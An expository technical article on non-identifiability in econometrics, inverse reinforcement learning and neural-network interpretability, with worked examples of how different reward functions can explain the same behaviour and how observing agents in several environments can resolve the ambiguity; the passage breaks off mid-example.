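# Non-identifiability in reward learning, probing and value inference

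## When different hypotheses predict the same observations

An unknown quantity is *identifiable* if unlimited observations of a given kind, together with stated assumptions, determine it uniquely. Many quantities are not identifiable, because several hypotheses about them can predict exactly the same data, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish these hypotheses. Machine learning researchers face this problem when they infer a person's goals from behaviour, train a model to predict which of two answers people prefer, or try to explain what a neural network computes internally. Economists and statisticians developed most of the vocabulary for this problem around 1950.

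Suppose y = (a + b)x, and an investigator who can choose x and measure y wants to find a and b. Setting x = 1 gives y = 5, so a + b = 5. Setting x = 2 gives y = 10, so again a + b = 5. The pairs (2, 3), (5, 0) and (−100, 105) all fit every measurement the investigator could take. Such pairs are *observationally equivalent*, meaning they predict the same observations of the kind available. All pairs that sum to 5 form an *equivalence class*. The sum is identifiable, but the individual values of a and b are not.

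Having too little data is a different problem. If each reading of y carries some random error, ten readings might place the sum between 4.6 and 5.4, and a hundred times as many would shrink that margin about tenfold, but the margin on a would stay infinite. In *Task-Aware Identifiability*, Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026) give a general proof that more observations of the same kind don't help. If two hidden states give a single observation the same probability distribution, the distribution of m independent observations is the product of m identical copies, so it is also the same for both states. If the two states are equally likely beforehand, any guess between them will be wrong half the time, however many observations there are. The proof assumes that the way of observing stays fixed, and a new kind of observation may well separate the states.

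How much this ignorance matters depends on what the investigator wants to do. The sum a + b is enough to predict that y will be 50 at x = 10. But if someone doubles b, so that y = (a + 2b)x, the pair (2, 3) predicts 8x and the pair (5, 0) predicts 5x. The old data can't show which prediction is right, because they fit both pairs equally well.

### Origins in econometrics and statistics

In *Identification Problems in Economic Model Construction* (1949), the economist Tjalling Koopmans divided inference into two steps. The first goes from the observations to their probability distribution, and the second goes from that distribution to the equations that describe economic behaviour. Larger samples help only with the first step. *The Identification of Structural Characteristics* (Koopmans and Reiersol, 1950) gave the definitions still in use. A *structure* is a complete account of the hidden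 variables and how they produce the observed ones, and a *model* is the set of structures the investigator is willing to consider. A structure is identifiable within a model if no other structure in the model generates the same distribution. Even when a structure is not identifiable, a feature of it may be, if that feature has the same value in every structure in the model that generates the same distribution. The sum a + b is such a feature when the distribution depends on a and b only through their sum.

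Identifiability depends on the assumptions as well as the data, and sometimes on the facts being studied. In one example, two quantities lie on a straight line of slope β, and both are measured with normally distributed error. If the true values are also normally distributed, the distribution of the measurements has only five parameters (two means, two variances and a covariance), and any slope can reproduce them, given suitable hidden variances. If the true values are not normally distributed, the measurements' departure from normality determines β. The data can therefore show whether β is identifiable.

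Koopmans and Reiersol also recognized that an unidentified structure is good enough for what they called "prediction without change in structure", but they thought the most relevant economic problems involved an actual or hypothetical change in structure. Doubling b is an example of such a change.

Rothenberg (1971), in *Identification in Parametric Models*, supplied a test that needs only calculus. The *information matrix* measures how sharply the probability of the data responds when the parameters move in each direction. Under weak regularity conditions, the parameters are locally identifiable exactly when this matrix is nonsingular, meaning that every direction makes some difference. For y = (a + b)x with normal error of variance σ², the matrix is

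(Σx² / σ²) × [1 1; 1 1].

Its determinant is zero, and moving in the direction (1, −1), which raises a and lowers b by the same amount, leaves the predictions unchanged. More readings increase Σx² but leave the determinant at zero. The test is local, so it rules out only nearby alternatives. If y = a²x, for example, a = 3 has no equivalent neighbour, but a = −3 fits just as well. Dufour and Hsiao (2008) note that nobody can consistently estimate an unidentified parameter, meaning that no estimate of it converges to the true value as the sample grows.

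### Narrowing the answer without reaching it

According to Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, econometricians treated identification as a yes-or-no matter for most of the twentieth century. One exception was Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 derived bounds on the slope of a regression line when the explanatory variable is measured with error. A systematic literature on *partial identification* began to develop only in the 1990s. It deals with cases where data and assumptions narrow the range of possible answers but don't reduce it to a single point.

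Missing data are the standard example, and *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (Manski, 2003) gives the formula for the range of possible answers. Suppose that 80% of the people in a survey answer a yes-or-no question and 60% of those say yes. People who answer yes then make up 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of the population. The 20% who didn't answer might all have said no or all have said yes, so the true share is between 48% and 68%. A larger survey estimates both ends more precisely, but if 20% of people still don't answer, the interval is still 20 points wide.

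Assumptions can narrow the interval. If between 40% and 80% of the people who did not answer would have said yes, the interval shrinks to 56–64%. If they resemble those who answered, it becomes exactly 60%. Each of these is an *identifying assumption*, one that shrinks the equivalence class but that the data do not establish. No pattern of answers could refute the second assumption, since it concerns only people who did not answer. The more an investigator assumes, the less believable the conclusion becomes, a trade-off Manski calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

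### Data sources and uses

Applying these ideas to AI requires some terms from the theory of decisions over time. An agent is in one of a set of *states* and chooses among *actions*. *Transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state, given the current state and action. A *reward function* R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to moving from state s to state s′ by action a. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂, … have the total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total.

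*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) treats a source of data as a function f of the reward function. f(R) is what a learner with unlimited data would observe if R were the true reward function, such as the policy of an agent who pursues R or a person's comparisons between courses of events. Two reward functions R1 and R2 are in the same class exactly when f(R1) = f(R2). A learner that fits the data perfectly may settle on any member of the true reward function's class.

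What people do with the learned reward is also a function, g. It might turn a reward function into an optimal policy, for instance. The ambiguity of f is harmless for g when

f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2), for all R1 and R2.

In the opening example, where f(a, b) = a + b, the prediction 10(a + b) passes this test and (a + 2b)x fails it. Jiao and colleagues prove the same condition for hidden states, observations and tasks of any kind, and note that it means the answer must depend only on the equivalence class. Skalse and colleagues give the corollary that anything computed from an ambiguous object is at least as ambiguous as that object, so further processing never recovers information lost in the observation.

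A commuter can go to work by bicycle, for a reward of 4, or by bus, which is equally likely to be on time or late. Under R1, an on-time bus ride is worth 10 and a late one 0. R2 swaps these values, as if the commuter enjoyed the extra time to read. The process ends on arrival, so discounting has no effect. The bus has an expected reward of 5 under both functions, so a commuter who chooses by expected reward will behave the same way under either, and no record of these journeys, however long, can distinguish R1 from R2.

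The ambiguity is harmless for planning trips on the same bus line, because both reward functions recommend the bus. Skalse and Abate (2024) prove a similar but much more general result in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For two standard models of a noisily rational agent, all the reward functions that fit the behaviour rank all policies in the same order, as long as the environment doesn't change and the model of the agent is correct.

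If the bus company now raises punctuality to 90%, the bus gives an average reward of 9 under R1 and 1 under R2. The bus is still the better choice under R1, but the bicycle is better under R2. If R1 is true and the learner happened to settle on R2, the commuter loses an average of 5 in reward per trip by following its advice. This happens even though R2 fits the same data as well as before, because the learner is now using R2 to give advice under different conditions.

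Skalse and colleagues prove that even a small change in the environment can do large harm. If an action's transition probabilities change at all, then for any number, some reward function in the true one's class gives the action that average reward. Suppose the chance of a punctual ride rises from 50% to 51%. Under a reward function that gives 5,005 to a punctual ride and −4,995 to a late one, the average reward rises from 5 to 105. The theorem relies on rewards that depend on the next state, and the example relies on very large ones. If all rewards lie between 0 and 10, the extra percentage point shifts the average by at most 0.1, too little to change the choice. The worst case is therefore less alarming if there are independent grounds for limiting the size of rewards, though that limit is itself an identifying assumption.

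### Explanations of a neural network

A neural network computes its output in *layers*. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous layer, computes weighted sums of them, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes the results on. These intermediate numbers are the network's *activations*. Training adjusts the weights. A language model takes text as input and outputs a probability for each possible next word or word fragment.

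An investigator with full access can read every weight and activation in a network, but cannot directly observe which property of the input an activation represents or which part of the network produces a given behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes treating explanations of this kind as unknowns in a statistical model, with the activations as the variables of a causal system. It distinguishes estimation error, which varies with the sample and the random seed, from non-identifiability, where incompatible explanations fit equally well.

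The paper traces non-identifiability to two sources. The first is *underspecification*, where many predictive rules fit the same data. It is mostly a problem for methods that only read activations. The second is *overdetermination*, where several mechanisms inside the network are each sufficient for the behaviour. It is a problem for methods that change parts of the network to see what breaks. For example, if two activations both copy a positive input x and the next layer outputs the larger of the two, setting either one to zero doesn't change the output, so each looks unnecessary. Setting them to 3 and 7 and then swapping the values gives 7 both times. This shows that either activation can determine the output, which zeroing one at a time could not reveal.

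### Six responses

When an equivalence class has more than one member, investigators can respond in six ways, which they often combine. The pairs that sum to 5 are enough to compare these responses.

The investigator can fix a convention by declaring that b = 0 and reporting a = 5. Koopmans and Reiersol call such a choice a normalization rule when it fixes the units of a hidden variable. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) describes two normalizations, one from econometrics and one from machine learning, that each pick one reward function from those that fit an expert's behaviour. A convention is harmless as long as every use of a and b depends only on their sum. It is an error to treat b = 0 as a discovery and predict that doubling b will have no effect.

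One option is to restrict the hypotheses. Outside knowledge may establish that b = 3, and then a = 2 follows. This restriction is a claim about the world, so it can be false. Koopmans and Reiersol warned against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable, and they pointed to a partial safeguard. In their linear economic models, the restrictions used to identify an equation can be tested against the data if there are more of them than identification requires, but not if there are only just enough.

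*Preferring simple hypotheses* is not a neutral way to break ties, because the choice depends on how simplicity is measured. (5, 0) has the fewest nonzero numbers, while (2.5, 2.5) has the smallest sum of squares, and when b doubles they predict 5x and 7.5x respectively. Manski (2026) complains that "simplicity" is vague and knows of no serious foundation for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Some learning theorists defend the preference as a good means of learning, without assuming that the truth is simple. That defence may justify a method that predicts well under familiar conditions, but it gives little reason to trust the method's choice between hypotheses that make the same predictions under those conditions.

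Varying the conditions can resolve the ambiguity. If the investigator also has readings from a period when b had doubled, and these give a + 2b = 8, subtraction gives b = 3 and a = 2. Skalse and colleagues prove that two sources together always leave less ambiguity than either does alone, provided that each distinguishes between some hypotheses that the other does not, but a second source doesn't help if it leaves the same hypotheses indistinguishable.

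Instead of waiting for different circumstances, the investigator can intervene on the system by setting b to zero and reading off a. This is easier with neural networks than with economies, since anyone with access can overwrite an activation and rerun the network. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) counts interventions, natural shifts in the data and built-in preferences among hypotheses as separate ways to constrain the equivalence class. According to the paper, researchers using them can still recover only a class of internal structures consistent with the available variations and assumptions, rather than a unique set of concepts.

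The investigator can answer a weaker question, reporting only a + b or, as with the survey, an interval. Manski (2026) argues that someone who has to act can do so without first picking one hypothesis, by comparing how each action would turn out under every hypothesis consistent with the data.

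## Rewards inferred from the behaviour of a rational agent

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. The investigator knows the states, actions, transition probabilities and discount factor, and observes the agent's policy π. Researchers have used IRL to study animals, and to obtain reward functions for tasks that are easier to demonstrate than to specify. Skalse and Abate point out that understanding an agent's motives requires knowing its true reward function, while merely imitating the agent does not.

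An investigator sees only the agent's actions, but can estimate the probability of each action in each state given enough data. If the agent keeps returning to every state, the share of visits on which it takes a given action converges to that action's probability. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) separates this estimation from the inverse problem itself, which assumes the policy is known perfectly, much as Koopmans separated his two steps of inference.

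The investigator must also assume a *planner*, a map from reward functions to the policies agents follow. A rational planner is the easiest case, because the investigator has to infer only the agent's aims, not its errors as well.

### Constant rewards and the set of explanations

If every transition gives the same reward c, every policy has the same discounted return, c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ). All policies are therefore optimal, so a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this "degeneracy" as a key issue and characterized all the reward functions that make a given policy optimal.

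Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend only on the state. Write the rewards as a vector R. Let P_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and P_π the matrix under the agent's policy. The policy is optimal exactly when

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a.

The vector (I − γP_π)⁻¹R equals R + γP_πR + γ²P_π²R + …, which is the expected total discounted reward from each state if the agent follows π. Multiplying it by P_π or P_a averages this total over the next state. The inequality therefore requires the average total after the agent's action to be at least as high as after any other action. R = 0 always satisfies it, with equality. If R satisfies it, so does any positive multiple of R plus a constant.

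Suppose an agent can move freely among three states, A, B and C, or stay where it is, and always chooses B. The inequalities reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A) and R(B) ≥ R(C). The rewards (0, 1, 0.9) for A, B and C fit this behaviour, and so do (0.9, 1, 0). If B became unavailable, a rational agent would choose C under the first reward function and A under the second.

Amin and Singh distinguish this kind of ambiguity, which observations in other environments can reduce, from the ambiguity of scale and shift. In their setting, R and 2R + 5 have the same optimal policies in every environment, so choosing between them is like choosing a unit of measurement. Constant rewards are harder to identify because an agent with a constant reward is indifferent and may do anything, including behave exactly like an agent that wants to be in B. A method guaranteed to recognize indifference would therefore misjudge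 some agents that are not indifferent. So Amin and Singh count a method as successful if it identifies every non-constant reward function up to scale and shift, whatever it does with constant ones.

Ng and Russell addressed this problem by using linear programming to choose the reward function that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from suboptimal ones. With rewards limited to the range from 0 to 1, this rule produces (0, 1, 0) in the three-state example. It gives A and C the same reward, although the agent's behaviour offers no evidence that they are equally good.

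### Potential shaping

Rewards that depend on transitions leave a further freedom, which came to light through a practical problem. Designers often add bonuses to a reward function to help an agent learn faster, a technique known as *reward shaping*, and a badly chosen bonus can change what the agent ends up doing. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a class of bonuses that never change the optimal policies. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds

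γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each transition from s to s′.

To see why this is safe, add up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory s₀, s₁, …, sₙ:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and leave γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). As the trajectory grows longer, γⁿ shrinks to zero and the sum approaches −Φ(s₀). This depends only on the starting state, so it changes every policy's return by the same amount. If the process can end, final states need a potential of zero, because otherwise γⁿΦ(sₙ) would depend on where and when the agent finished.

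In a simple example, an agent can "stay" or "move" in each of two states, A and B, with γ = 0.5, Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 4. Entering B adds 0.5 × 4 − 0 = 2 to the reward, each step spent staying in B subtracts 2, and leaving B subtracts 4. A round trip from A to B and back adds 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0. Entering B and staying there forever also adds 2 − 1 − 0.5 − 0.25 − … = 0. If a designer gave a bonus of 2 for each arrival in B without the matching deductions, the agent could end up moving back and forth to collect it. Ng and colleagues trace some well-known "bugs" in reward shaping to bonuses that do not come from a potential.

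They also prove a converse, that any other change to the reward, except multiplying it by a positive number, may produce suboptimal policies in some environment. R and its shaped version have the same optimal policies in every environment with the same discount factor, so an observer can't tell from optimal behaviour in such environments which of the two an agent pursues.

Watching the agent learn may not help either. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* compares a learner that receives shaping rewards with one that doesn't but starts with the potential added to its estimates of each action's value. For several learning algorithms, the two make the same updates throughout, and under a broad category of policies their behaviour is indistinguishable. In these cases, an observer who doesn't know a learner's initial estimates can't tell whether its rewards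 include shaping.

### Redistribution over next states

The commuter's two reward functions, which swapped the rewards for a punctual and a late bus ride, differ by a change that potential shaping doesn't cover. Skalse and colleagues call it *S′-redistribution*, where S′ is the next state. It covers every change to R(s, a, s′) that preserves the expected reward for each state s and action a. A transition that never happens has no weight in the expectation, so its reward can change by any amount.

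The change leaves no trace in behaviour because a rational agent evaluates actions by expected totals. Let Q(s, a) be the expected total from taking action a in state s and following a given policy afterwards. It satisfies

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′)] + γE[Q(s′, a′)],

where a′ is the action the policy takes in the next state. Given the policy and the transition probabilities, the expected rewards determine Q, and rearranging the equation recovers the expected rewards from Q. Knowing Q exactly would therefore identify the expected rewards, but not how each one is divided among the possible next states.

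This ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action, as Cao and colleagues assume. In a fixed environment, this assumption loses no generality, because averaging R(s, a, s′) over next states gives a reward f(s, a) that ranks all policies in the same way. But Skalse and Abate stress that the two rewards are equivalent only under the transition probabilities used for the averaging.

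### Optimal and noisy agents

Most IRL methods assume one of three planners. An *optimal* agent takes only actions with the highest Q(s, a), calculated assuming that it will also act optimally later. A *Boltzmann-rational* agent uses the same Q but takes each action with probability proportional to exp(βQ(s, a)), so it makes mistakes, but worse ones less often. The higher β is, the fewer mistakes it makes.

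A *maximum-causal-entropy* (MCE) agent maximizes its reward plus a bonus for acting randomly. In each state the bonus is λH(π), where H(π) = −Σₐ π(a|s) log π(a|s) is the entropy of its choice and λ is a weight. Its action probabilities have the same exponential form, with β = 1/λ, but its Q includes the bonuses it expects later. Skalse and Abate suggest that this may be a plausible model of bounded rationality, since someone prone to slips has reason to avoid plans that a single slip would ruin.

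Optimal behaviour reveals the least about the reward function. If the agent takes every optimal action with positive probability, any action it never takes must be inferior. Skalse and colleagues show that every reward function consistent with this behaviour can be constructed by choosing any number Ψ(s) for each state, then giving each optimal action an expected reward of Ψ(s) − γE[Ψ(s′)] and every other action less than the same expression gives for it. Ψ(s) is then the highest expected discounted total reward the agent can achieve from s. The policy shows which actions are inferior, but puts no limit on how inferior they are.

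Assuming that the agent uses all its optimal actions also rules out a constant reward in most cases. A constant reward makes every action optimal, so the agent would sometimes take each of them, and a single action that it never takes is enough to rule this reward out. Skalse and colleagues concede that the assumption may be demanding. They consider a mistaken assumption only mildly harmful when the goal is to compute an optimal policy, because the learned reward function at least won't make a suboptimal action optimal.

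Noisy agents reveal more, because the frequency of their mistakes measures how much the mistakes cost. For both noisy planners,

log[π(a|s)/π(b|s)] = β[Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)].

If β = 1 and an agent in A moves to B 80% of the time and otherwise stays, the Q-value of moving exceeds that of staying by log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.39. If an agent always moves, we can infer only that moving is better. A noisy agent's policy therefore determines the differences in Q between actions in the same state, but adding a constant to all the Q-values in a state leaves the policy unchanged. Skalse and colleagues prove that these changes correspond exactly to potential shaping, so a noisy policy determines the reward function up to shaping and redistribution. This requires knowing β, because doubling β and halving all the rewards gives the same policy.

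Both noisy planners leave the reward function undetermined in the same ways, but the reward functions that fit a policy under one can be entirely different from those that fit it under the other. For example, suppose that γ = 0.5 and β = 1, and that an agent in A moves to B 80% of the time, while in B it is equally likely to stay or move. No reward function produces this policy under both planners. An MCE agent takes into account the bonus it will receive for randomness, which is larger in B because it chooses evenly there, while a Boltzmann-rational agent receives no such bonus.

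All these results assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, but observed trajectories may not show this. A noisy agent takes every action with some probability, so it eventually visits every state it can reach, leaving only the rewards of unreachable transitions wholly unconstrained. But an optimal agent that starts in B and stays there never shows what it would do in A. Skalse and colleagues explain that rewards in unvisited states can then take almost any values, as long as the rewards for entering those states offset them enough that going there doesn't become attractive.

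### A reward function for every choice of values

For MCE agents, Cao and colleagues give an explicit formula for all the reward functions that fit. Let V(s) be the highest expected total, bonuses included, that the agent can achieve from state s. For rewards f(s, a), V and the agent's policy satisfy

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp{(f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)])/λ},

π(a|s) = exp{(f(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] − V(s))/λ}.

Their Theorem 1 takes any policy π that gives every action a positive probability, and any function v that assigns a number to each state. Exactly one reward function makes π the agent's policy and v its value function:

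f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) − γE[v(s′)] + v(s).

The proof begins by putting this f into the equation for V and trying V = v. Then f(s, a) + γE[v(s′)] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s), and the right-hand side becomes

λ log Σₐ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s) + λ log Σₐ π(a|s) = v(s),

because the probabilities sum to 1. So v is a solution.

It remains to show that there is no other. Suppose V is also a solution, and let g = (V − v)/λ. The equation for V then simplifies to

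exp(g(s)) = Σₐ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(s′)]).

Let m be the smallest value of g. Every term E[g(s′)] is an average of values of g, so it is at least m, and the right-hand side is at least exp(γm). In the state where g equals m, this gives m ≥ γm, so m ≥ 0 because γ < 1. The same argument shows that the largest value of g is at most 0. So g is zero everywhere and V = v.

Substituting f and v into the second equation gives the policy π. Solving that equation for f shows that every reward function that produces π has this form, with v as its value function.

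Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, there are nk rewards to find. The policy gives k probabilities in each state, but these sum to 1, so only n(k − 1) of its numbers are independent. That leaves nk − n(k − 1) = n free numbers, one value v(s) for each state. Raising every v(s) by the same amount only adds a constant to the reward, so there are n − 1 substantive degrees of freedom. The term v(s) − γE[v(s′)] is potential shaping with Φ = −v, averaged over next states.

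Cao and colleagues illustrated the theorem with 10 states, 5 actions, γ = 0.95 and randomly generated rewards. There are 50 rewards, one for each state and action, and the policy leaves 10 degrees of freedom in them. They gave an optimization procedure the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error. The procedure searched for rewards and values that reproduced the policy, starting from six random points. The fitting error fell close to zero, and the policy computed from the learned rewards differed from the true one by amounts on the order of one ten-thousandth, but the learned rewards were still wrong.

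### Two states and three motives

The two-state environment is small enough to work out by hand. Let γ = 0.5 and λ = 1, and suppose that in either state the agent picks the action leading to B with probability 0.8. It therefore moves from A 80% of the time, and stays in B 80% of the time. Keep v(A) = 0 and try three values for v(B). With v(B) = 2, for example, the reward for moving from A is log 0.8 − 0.5 × 2 + 0 = −1.22. The full results are:

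| | Stay in A | Move from A to B | Stay in B | Move from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(B) = 0 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| v(B) = 2 | −1.61 | −1.22 | 0.78 | 0.39 |
| v(B) = −2 | −1.61 | 0.78 | −1.22 | −3.61 |

If v(B) = 2, the agent receives a positive reward whenever it is in B, whichever action it takes there. If v(B) = −2, it receives a negative reward whenever it is in B, but a positive reward for moving there. For example, B might be having a job and A being unemployed. In the first case, the agent enjoys the work. In the second, the work is unpleasant, but the job comes with a signing bonus, and quitting is penalised more than staying.

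The behaviour is identical because the policy fixes only the combined advantage of going to B, which is log 4 ≈ 1.39. With v(B) = 2, the action leading to B gives 0.39 more immediate reward and 0.5 × 2 = 1 more future value. With v(B) = −2, it gives 2.39 more immediate reward and 1 less future value. Cao and colleagues identify this mixing of immediate reward with the value of future states as the source of the problem.

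When v(B) = 0, the two states are equally valuable and the whole advantage comes from the immediate reward. Cao and colleagues argue that many IRL methods implicitly assume this. These methods model the probability of an action as proportional to exp(f(s, a)), which amounts to assuming that the agent is myopic.

The three reward functions rank all policies in the same order, so the investigator can use any of them to choose a policy in this environment. But the difference between them matters if someone wants to help the agent by placing it in B without the reward or penalty for moving there. This would raise the agent's expected total by 2 if v(B) = 2 and lower it by 2 if v(B) = −2. The agent's choices can't show which value is correct, because it never has the option of starting in B without first receiving that reward or penalty.

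Restricting the hypotheses can resolve the ambiguity. Suppose the reward depends only on the state the agent is in, so that staying and moving earn the same reward. The whole advantage of 1.39 must then come from the value of the next state, which requires 0.5 × [v(B) − v(A)] = log 4, or v(B) − v(A) = 2.77. With v(A) = 0, the rewards are −1.61 in A and 1.16 in B, unique up to a constant. Under this assumption, the agent is better off in B.

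The policy can refute this assumption but not confirm it. If the agent still moved from A with probability 0.8 but stayed in B with probability only 0.6, the choices in A would require v(B) − v(A) to be 2.77, while those in B would require it to be 2 × log(0.6/0.4) = 0.81, so no reward that depends only on the state could explain the policy. In the original example the two requirements agree, but the three reward functions in the table also fit the policy, and none of them depends on the state alone.

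Cao and colleagues show that the restriction isn't always enough. Suppose an agent alternates between morning and evening states whatever it does, with γ = 0.5. Adding 1 to every morning reward and subtracting 2 from every evening reward doesn't affect its choices, because each morning's gain cancels the discounted loss of the following evening. Two states are *linked* if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. For deterministic transitions, Cao and colleagues prove that a policy identifies a state-only reward up to a constant exactly when a chain of linked states connects every pair of states. A and B meet this condition because an agent in A can choose either, but no chain connects a morning state to an evening state, since no state offers a choice between them.

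## Observing the agent in several environments

An agent's choices in one environment depend on both the reward for each action and the value of the states that action leads to. An investigator can often separate the two by changing where the actions lead. In the two-state example, an agent in A moves to B 80% of the time, and the reward functions with v(B) = 0, 2 and −2 are all consistent with this behavior. Suppose the investigator changes the environment so that "move" no longer leaves A. The agent knows about the change, but its discount factor, noisiness and reward for each action stay the same.

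Both actions in A now have the same future, so the immediate rewards alone determine the probability p that the agent chooses "move":

log[p/(1 − p)] = f(A, move) − f(A, stay).

The difference on the right is 1.39 if v(B) = 0, 0.39 if v(B) = 2 and 2.39 if v(B) = −2. The three reward functions therefore predict different behaviour in the altered world:

| | "Move" in A, original world | "Move" in A, altered world | "Stay" in B, altered world |
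|---|---|---|---|
| v(B) = 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| v(B) = 2 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| v(B) = −2 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.67 |

Observing p also singles out one reward function among the infinitely many that fit the original behaviour. By Cao and colleagues' formula, f(A, move) − f(A, stay) equals log 4 − 0.5[v(B) − v(A)], so

v(B) − v(A) = 2{log 4 − log[p/(1 − p)]},

which fixes the reward up to a constant. In the job example, p = 0.60 would mean that the agent enjoys the work, and p = 0.92 that it was after the signing bonus.

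A different discount factor can also distinguish the reward functions. An agent with γ = 0 ignores the future, so even in the original world the three reward functions would predict "move" in A with probabilities of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.92. An experimenter can lower an agent's effective discount factor by ending the process at random. For example, a 20% chance of stopping after each step lowers it from 0.5 to 0.4.

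### Representational and experimental ambiguity

Amin and Singh call ambiguity *experimental* if observing the agent in more environments can remove it. They call the remaining ambiguity, which comes from scale, shift and constant rewards, *representational*. They prove that an experimenter who can freely set the transition probabilities can eliminate the experimental ambiguity, even though the agent is perfectly rational and so makes no mistakes that could reveal more about its reward.

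Their method infers rewards from the gambles an agent accepts instead of from its mistakes. It first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent choose between pairs of states. Then, in every other state, it offers a choice between staying there forever and a lottery between the best and worst states. Suppose the earlier agent that always chose B from among A, B and C has true rewards of 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.9 for C. In C, the agent can stay or accept a lottery that leads permanently to B with probability q and to A otherwise. It refuses at q = 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and accepts at q = 0.9375, so C's reward lies between 0.875 and 0.9375 on a scale where A is 0 and B is 1. Each experiment halves the interval for all the intermediate states at once, so the number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε the permitted error.

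In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017), a person faces a sequence of tasks, each with reward θ + R. Here θ covers lasting concerns, such as courtesy to other drivers, and R is a known reward for the task at hand, such as parking the car. A learner that can choose R can measure θ by letting the person either stay in a state or go to a reference state worth zero. The person stays if θ + R is positive and leaves if it is negative, so the learner can raise or lower R after each choice to halve the range in which θ could lie.

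A learner that can't choose its tasks may never identify θ, because the same task may come up every day. In that case, though, it can copy what the person did the first time. Amin and colleagues therefore count mistakes, meaning tasks in which the learner's policy falls short of the person's best by more than ε. Their algorithm encloses all the remaining candidates for θ in an ellipsoid and acts as if the one at the centre were correct. After each mistake, the person's demonstration rules out half of the ellipsoid. With d unknown rewards between −1 and 1, the algorithm makes at most 2d(d + 1) log(4√d/ε) mistakes, whatever the order of the tasks. For d = 10 and ε = 0.1, the worst case is about 1,065 mistakes, which is a lot of demonstrations for one person to give. Any algorithm's worst-case number of mistakes is at least proportional to d log(1/ε).

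### When two environments are enough

Cao and colleagues give a general condition for noisy agents of the maximum-causal-entropy kind. An ambiguity survives in both environments only if the same change to the reward amounts to potential shaping in each, that is, if some functions w and w̃ satisfy

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)] for every state and action,

where the tildes mark the second environment. If this equation forces w or w̃ to be constant, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant. The environments may differ in their transition probabilities, their discount factors or both.

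Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this condition into a calculation. They build a matrix with a row for each state and action, and a column for each state in each environment. The entries are the coefficients of w and w̃ in w(s) − γE[w(s′)] and w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]. With n states, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when the matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the original and altered two-state worlds it is

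| | w(A) | w(B) | w̃(A) | w̃(B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Move" in A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Stay in B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Move from B to A | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 |

The last row is twice the third minus the first, and the other three are independent, so the rank is 3, as required. If the second world were the same as the first, the two halves of the matrix would be identical and the rank would be only 2.

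If only the discount factor changes between environments, whether the reward can be identified depends on whether the agent's actions affect its next state enough. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition determines whether a single environment identifies a reward that depends only on the state. An investigator who can justify assuming such a reward therefore doesn't need a second discount factor. Neither approach works for the agent that alternates between morning and evening whatever it does.

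Some ambiguities remain however many environments we observe the agent in. Suppose part of the state is *exogenous*, meaning that neither the agent nor the rest of the state influences it, like the weather, or share prices for a small investor. A bonus for every sunny day then adds the same expected total to every policy, so it doesn't affect behaviour. Rolland and colleagues prove that the full reward is unidentifiable in this case, even if the weather follows different patterns in different environments. The bonus makes no difference to predictions as long as the agent can't affect the weather, but it would matter for predicting whether the agent will move to a sunnier city.

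### How different the environments must be

The rank condition assumes that the investigator knows each policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows that the condition can guarantee little when policies have to be estimated. In its example, an agent with γ = 0.9 receives a reward of 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In the first environment, the agent goes to state 0 with probability 0.75 whichever action it takes. In the second, that probability is 0.25, except that one action in state 0 raises it by a small amount β.

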